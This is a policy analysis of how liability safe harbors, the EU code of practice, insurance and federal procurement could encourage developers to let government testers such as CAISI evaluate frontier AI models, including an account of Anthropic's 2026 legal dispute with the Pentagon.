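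Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped legislators write stricter liability bills, told Munis that SB 3444 was "pretty indefensible". Experts did not expect it to pass. In April, the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) showed no action since February, and the law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), dated 3 August, does not list it among enacted laws. Illinois instead passed its law on mandatory audits, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported. The tracker also lists an enacted Virginia measure on independent verification organizations, but its title refers to the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which suggests a study rather than a safe harbor.

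The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025 would protect a developer when its product makes an error while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, the developer would first have to release a model card, which describes the model, and a specification of how the model should behave. It wouldn't have to let anyone else test the model. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* shows the bill still with the Senate Commerce Committee. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers only selected topics, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which is about intimate images posted without consent.

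The "Great American AI Act", a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, takes the opposite approach. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), it would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. CAISI would issue the licenses, receive the results and refer problems to the attorney general. An audit could therefore lead to prosecution, as is normal for a compulsory inspection, and it would be strange for a developer to volunteer for one on those terms.

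None of these proposals gives developers legal protection for being tested by CAISI. Ohio's bill might even draw them away from government testing, because it would reward them for hiring private verifiers. A developer with few experts to lend would sensibly send them to the tester whose approval would help in court.

### Would a safe harbor improve testing?

Supporters of safe harbors want developers to look for flaws without fearing the results, and they also value predictability. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the 2025 version of the bill as voluntary and predictable, though it warned legislators against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should judge good faith. A small developer may care about predictability most, because one large lawsuit could put it out of business.

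A safe harbor can also require more of developers than a court would. A verifier can make a developer fix a whole class of weaknesses before anyone is hurt, instead of judging one injury afterward as a court does. Developers will accept a demanding test if the protection is valuable enough.

The main objection to a safe harbor is that liability gives companies an ongoing reason to be careful, and certification takes that reason away. The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared a "check-the-box" approach, in which a developer meets the certification requirements and then stops looking for new dangers. This is a serious problem for AI because attackers keep finding new ways past safeguards, so a model that passed an honest test in January may be unsafe by June. Ohio's requirement to report new risks answers part of this objection, but it applies only to risks the developer knows about,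 which gives the developer a small new reason not to look for them.

Private certifiers may also compete by being lenient. If two certifiers offer the same legal protection, a developer will prefer the one that is easier to satisfy. *Test Design* (2019), an economic analysis of sellers who choose their own tests, suggests that they tend to choose simple pass-or-fail certificates. Such a certificate can hide how narrowly the model passed. Government testers don't need developers' fees, so they have less financial reason to be lenient, but a government that badly wanted every company to join might also lower its standards.

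If the developer doesn't compensate people harmed by a certified model, the loss usually falls on the victims, who had no say in choosing the certifier. A safe harbor could avoid this by removing only punitive damages and leaving ordinary compensation in place. EPA made a similar division when it waived the punitive part of a fine but kept its right to recover what the company had saved. Protection from punitive damages could be very valuable to a developer worried about how a test report will look to an angry jury.

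The objections apply more strongly to immunity that depends on a certificate or a published plan than to protection that depends on what a developer did with the findings. Even so, a legislature would need to know roughly how much liability the protection removes, and there have been too few lawsuits over frontier models to estimate that. It might offer too little to change any decision, as EPA did with Performance Track, or so much that developers lose interest in safety.

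### The European code of practice

The European Union offers developers a different kind of legal benefit. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and requires those with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains in more detail how to meet these requirements.

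A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the act. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show in some other adequate way that it meets them, so it can expect more questions. The Commission, which has been able to fine these companies since August 2026, must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies. The act reserves that presumption for companies that follow official technical standards.

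The code's safety chapter calls for qualified outside evaluators to test signatories' most capable models, except when a model resembles one already shown to be safe enough or no suitable evaluator can be found. The legal benefit therefore depends more directly on testing than it does in most of the American bills. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

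The European arrangement shows that an easier way to prove compliance can attract most large developers, but those developers had to obey the act whether they signed or not. An American agency can't make a similar offer unless there is a federal duty to comply with. California already imposes duties on frontier developers, and New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027. A state with such duties could accept CAISI's tests as partial proof that a developer had followed its own safety framework. The public would give up less than it would if the state granted immunity.

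The code does not protect developers from injury lawsuits. Europe's revised product liability rules will soon make such claims easier. They expressly include software and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A company can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but not merely because it chose not to look. This brings Europe closer to the second row of the liability table, in which not knowing about a defect does not reduce the developer's liability.

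### What insurers could do

An insurer could reward testing without any new law. If testing makes a large claim less likely, the insurer can charge a tested developer less, as home insurers do for houses with burglar alarms. In the liability example, a $7 million discount for a developer that tests its model and fixes the problems it finds would have the same effect as the $7 million safe harbor, and injured people would keep their right to compensation.

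But insurance can also discourage testing. An insurer usually asks applicants about known dangers and may refuse to pay if they conceal one. A developer with a bad test result has to report it and pay a higher premium, or hide it and risk having a claim refused. A developer that hasn't tested can honestly say it knows of no dangers, unless the insurer insists on a test.

Insurance contracts are private, so there is little evidence of how insurers treat frontier developers. Insurers in general seem nervous about AI. Since January 2026 the insurance data company Verisk has offered them standard wording for excluding generative AI harms from ordinary business liability policies. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (Ryan, Vance and Boley, 2026) advises the people who price policies and handle claims to follow the many state bills that could create new grounds for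 lawsuits. No insurer has publicly offered a developer better terms for being tested by CAISI or UK AISI. Most of the results are secret, so an insurer would have to ask the developer for them, and sharing them would put another copy of the report outside the developer's control.

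## Government contracts and privileged access

A government can also reward testing by preferring to buy from developers that let it test their models. It needs no new AI safety law to do this.

### Three ways to reward a seller

An agency could make testing a condition of sale by considering only models that CAISI has evaluated. Developers would still have no legal duty to take part, but one that refused could not win the contract, so testing would not be voluntary in the ordinary sense.

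An agency could instead give tested models an advantage. Suppose it scores bids out of 100 and reserves 10 points for a CAISI evaluation. An untested model that earns 85 of the other 90 points would beat a tested model with a total of 80, but lose to one with a total of 90. The agency could also award more points for deeper testing, such as 3 points for a few days of testing on the finished product and 10 for a month on a version without safeguards.

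Goodwill from voluntary testing earns a developer no points when an agency scores bids. Federal agencies normally have to announce how they will judge bids, and a losing bidder can challenge an award based on anything else. Goodwill is therefore most useful before a competition starts, when officials are deciding what they need and which products to try. If an agency rewards testing only with points or goodwill, a developer can skip testing and still sell to that agency.

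### What federal buyers ask for now

The clearest link between CAISI and federal purchasing is CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced the agreement on 18 March. Under it, CAISI helps develop ways to evaluate models on USAi, a GSA platform where federal staff can try AI systems. GSA's own announcement adds that CAISI will help it choose benchmarks and run hands-on tests, and that the two will write checklists for other agencies. Neither announcement includes a requirement that developers let CAISI test their models.

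The NIST announcement mentions "pre-deployment assessments", but here the phrase seems to mean tests before an agency starts using a model. The public may have been using the same model for months.

USAi could still help a developer win business. GSA promotes it as a place to explore models "prior to making procurement decisions". In June, Bordoloi (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using it and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. A model that does well there has an advantage when those agencies buy, even if its developer has never given CAISI access to an unreleased version.

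GSA has also issued a contract clause for AI as a temporary measure ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, list the key duties in the June draft, which required sellers to respect the government's ownership of its data, keep their staff from looking at it, keep models under US jurisdiction, report incidents and follow a set of "Unbiased AI Principles". A developer could meet these duties without showing CAISI anything.

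The duties in the June draft applied to the whole supply chain, so a developer that sold its model to a contractor would have to meet them even if it never dealt with the government itself. GSA could use the same method to require testing.

### What the business is worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the main ruling in favor of Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic told the court that losing all its business with federal agencies and defense contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

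The order doesn't give Anthropic's total revenue, but if "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, total revenue must be at least that much, and the $100 million agreement is at most 5% of it. The true share is probably far smaller, since most of Anthropic's customers are neither agencies nor defense contractors. It would be 1% at $10 billion of revenue and 0.25% at $40 billion. Anthropic also has other federal business, so it depends on the government more than this agreement alone suggests.

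Anthropic told the court it could lose billions of dollars, at least twenty times the agreement's annual value. Much of that money would presumably come from contractors, because the Pentagon had tried to stop them from doing any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, but the government did not rebut the figure. Developers therefore have much more to gain from avoiding a government ban than from winning one more contract.

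A hypothetical example shows that a government contract alone would give a developer little reason to accept deep testing. Suppose testing raises a developer's chance of winning $100 million a year by ten percentage points, which adds $10 million a year in expected sales. If the developer's total revenue is $20 billion a year, it sells about $1.6 billion in 30 days. If waiting 30 days for test results loses it only 1% of those sales, it loses $16 million per release, and it may release several models a year. The expected contract revenue would cover some staff time in Washington but not the delay.

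Private buyers could make the reward larger by copying federal requirements. Many buyers of face recognition software already expect sellers to take NIST's tests, and a bank without AI experts might borrow a federal standard for chatbots. Businesses do notice what the government thinks of a supplier. After the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But they were reacting to a ban, and nobody knows whether they would react as strongly to a good test result. Private buyers also have no federal testing requirement to copy so far.

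### Trusted partners, clearances and electricity

Developers may also want things from the government that aren't contracts. Some of these benefits already exist, while others are only ideas.

| Benefit | Evidence for it | Connection with testing |
|---|---|---|
| A say in choosing trusted partners | In the June 2026 executive order | Part of the same voluntary framework |
| Credibility with security agencies | Lawyers' inference | Expected to follow from early cooperation |
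| Security clearance | Documented for Anthropic | None in the court's account |
| Help against spies | Proposed by researchers | In exchange for information about internal models |
| Energy for data centers | Proposed by researchers | In exchange for information about internal models |

The best-documented benefit is a say in choosing partners. A developer could use it to give its most important customers a new model first. The benefit is smaller if officials insist on approving the list of partners, as they reportedly did last summer. A developer that stays out of the testing can choose its early customers without anyone's approval.

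The law firm Morrison Foerster suggests to its clients that early engagement may build credibility with national security agencies and create opportunities to educate officials. This is sensible advice, but the order doesn't promise either benefit.

A security clearance lets a company work on classified projects, and it might let its engineers read test results they otherwise couldn't. Anthropic got a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after the Pentagon's security agency vetted it for 18 months. Developers can seek a clearance for ordinary defense work, so they don't need to join a testing program to get one.

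Stix and colleagues propose a bargain in which developers would tell the government about their internal AI systems and could get energy and better security in return. Either could be worth far more to a developer than a $100 million contract. A developer without enough electricity can't train its next model on time, and a foreign intelligence service is harder to defend against than the opponents a company's security staff usually face. The government could offer data center sites on similar terms. But none of the announced CAISI agreements includes such a bargain.

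### How Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon

Before 2026, Anthropic had a good record with the government. Intelligence and defense agencies had been using its Claude models since 2024, the year it agreed to let CAISI's predecessor test them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new Claude model before the military uses it, with prompts that imitate real tasks and without Anthropic's supervision.

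Anthropic let the military use Claude for purposes such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but not the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

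Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

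Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March that it was a supply-chain risk. The same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the four-page case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract.

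### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California it challenged a designation under a law on military purchasing, along with the penalties that Trump and Hegseth had announced. In Washington it challenged a second designation, made under a broader 2018 supply-chain law, because only the federal appeals court there can review designations under that law.

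In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the penalties on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation broke the purchasing law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a later version. Lin noted that the government had not explained why its own tests of each model would fail to catch this. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from another company.

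The Washington court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, saying it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion. The majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. The majority also thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law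 requires deliberate subversion and was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings are in force, and they don't contradict each other because they apply different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored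 the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

Although the dispute was not about CAISI, it shows that a developer can cooperate with government testers, even letting the military examine every model, and still lose government business when it refuses a contract term. The majority's reasoning also limits what testing can do for a supplier, because a test covers one version of a model and the Pentagon said it was worried about what the company might do to the next one.

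The Pentagon was using its purchasing power to try to remove restrictions, one of which Anthropic had defended by arguing that its model wasn't reliable enough. A military can fairly argue that its suppliers shouldn't decide which lawful operations it may carry out. But a developer watching this dispute would learn that an important customer wanted fewer limits on its models, which isn't the same as wanting safer ones.

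The government still wanted Anthropic's products after Trump's order. In April, weeks after the order, senior White House officials were talking with Amodei about cooperating on Mythos. According to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, probably for its ability to find software flaws.

### What vendors write when a government asks

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied what happens when public buyers ask vendors to describe their own AI systems. The buyers were American state and local governments in the GovAI Coalition, whose AI FactSheet form has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data and performance. Completing the form is a first step for vendors that want to join the coalition or sell to its members. The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, for about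 20 hours in total, and analyzed 39 completed forms.

Vendors said they filled in the form to get noticed and stand out from competitors. One wanted "any exposure, especially for small companies". Several hoped openness would lead to a long relationship with a government, and one had found that sharing more brought better opportunities. Most also supported more rigorous evaluation, often because they expected it to make their products stand out.

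Their answers were much less rigorous. The researchers scored the forms from 1 to 3 on several subjects. Of the 39 forms, 16 got the top score on the product's purpose, while 22 got the lowest score on training data. Performance results were missing from 21 forms, although 18 of those named a way of measuring performance. One vendor that did give figures reported how much time its product saved in writing reports, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't measure how often the reports are wrong.

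Vendors gave two main reasons for withholding information. They feared that competitors would get it through public records requests, and one said of its methods, "that's our edge". Many had also built their products on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it. To find out, a city would have to get the answer from the model's developer, such as OpenAI, with which it may have no contract.

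The coalition did little to encourage better answers. Its reviewers mainly checked whether a form was complete, and some officials didn't want technical detail. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form is useful for starting a conversation, but that governments also need independent audits, trials or tests of their own.

These vendors were much smaller than frontier developers, with no more than 200 employees each. All the participants came from bodies involved with the coalition or from agencies evaluating AI, so they may be more interested in disclosure than most. OpenAI doesn't need a local government's website to get noticed, but it has the same reasons to keep its methods secret, and confidential testing protects that secrecy better than a public form does.

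### A completed form or a deep test

Vendors give public buyers what those buyers check for. The coalition checked whether vendors had answered the questions, so vendors answered them. The Pentagon tests models itself before using them, so military suppliers have to offer models that work.

Even the Pentagon mainly tests whether a model suits its own needs. An agency that wants a model to summarize documents will care about accuracy and leaks. It has little reason to pay for a month of work on whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon, because any harm would fall on the public rather than on its own operations. Agencies also usually buy models that are already on sale, so their testing comes too late to affect the release.

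GSA could change this by requiring deeper tests in its contracts. The contracts would have to give testers access to the model before release and without safeguards, and specify how long testers have and what the developer must do about a serious flaw. GSA would probably also have to buy for many agencies at once to make the reward large enough.

It would be easy to write a simpler rule that lets agencies buy models only from developers with a CAISI agreement, but that rule would change much less. It would put pressure on any company that had not signed, but the five developers with agreements would already qualify and could keep selling to the government while giving CAISI three days with a finished model.
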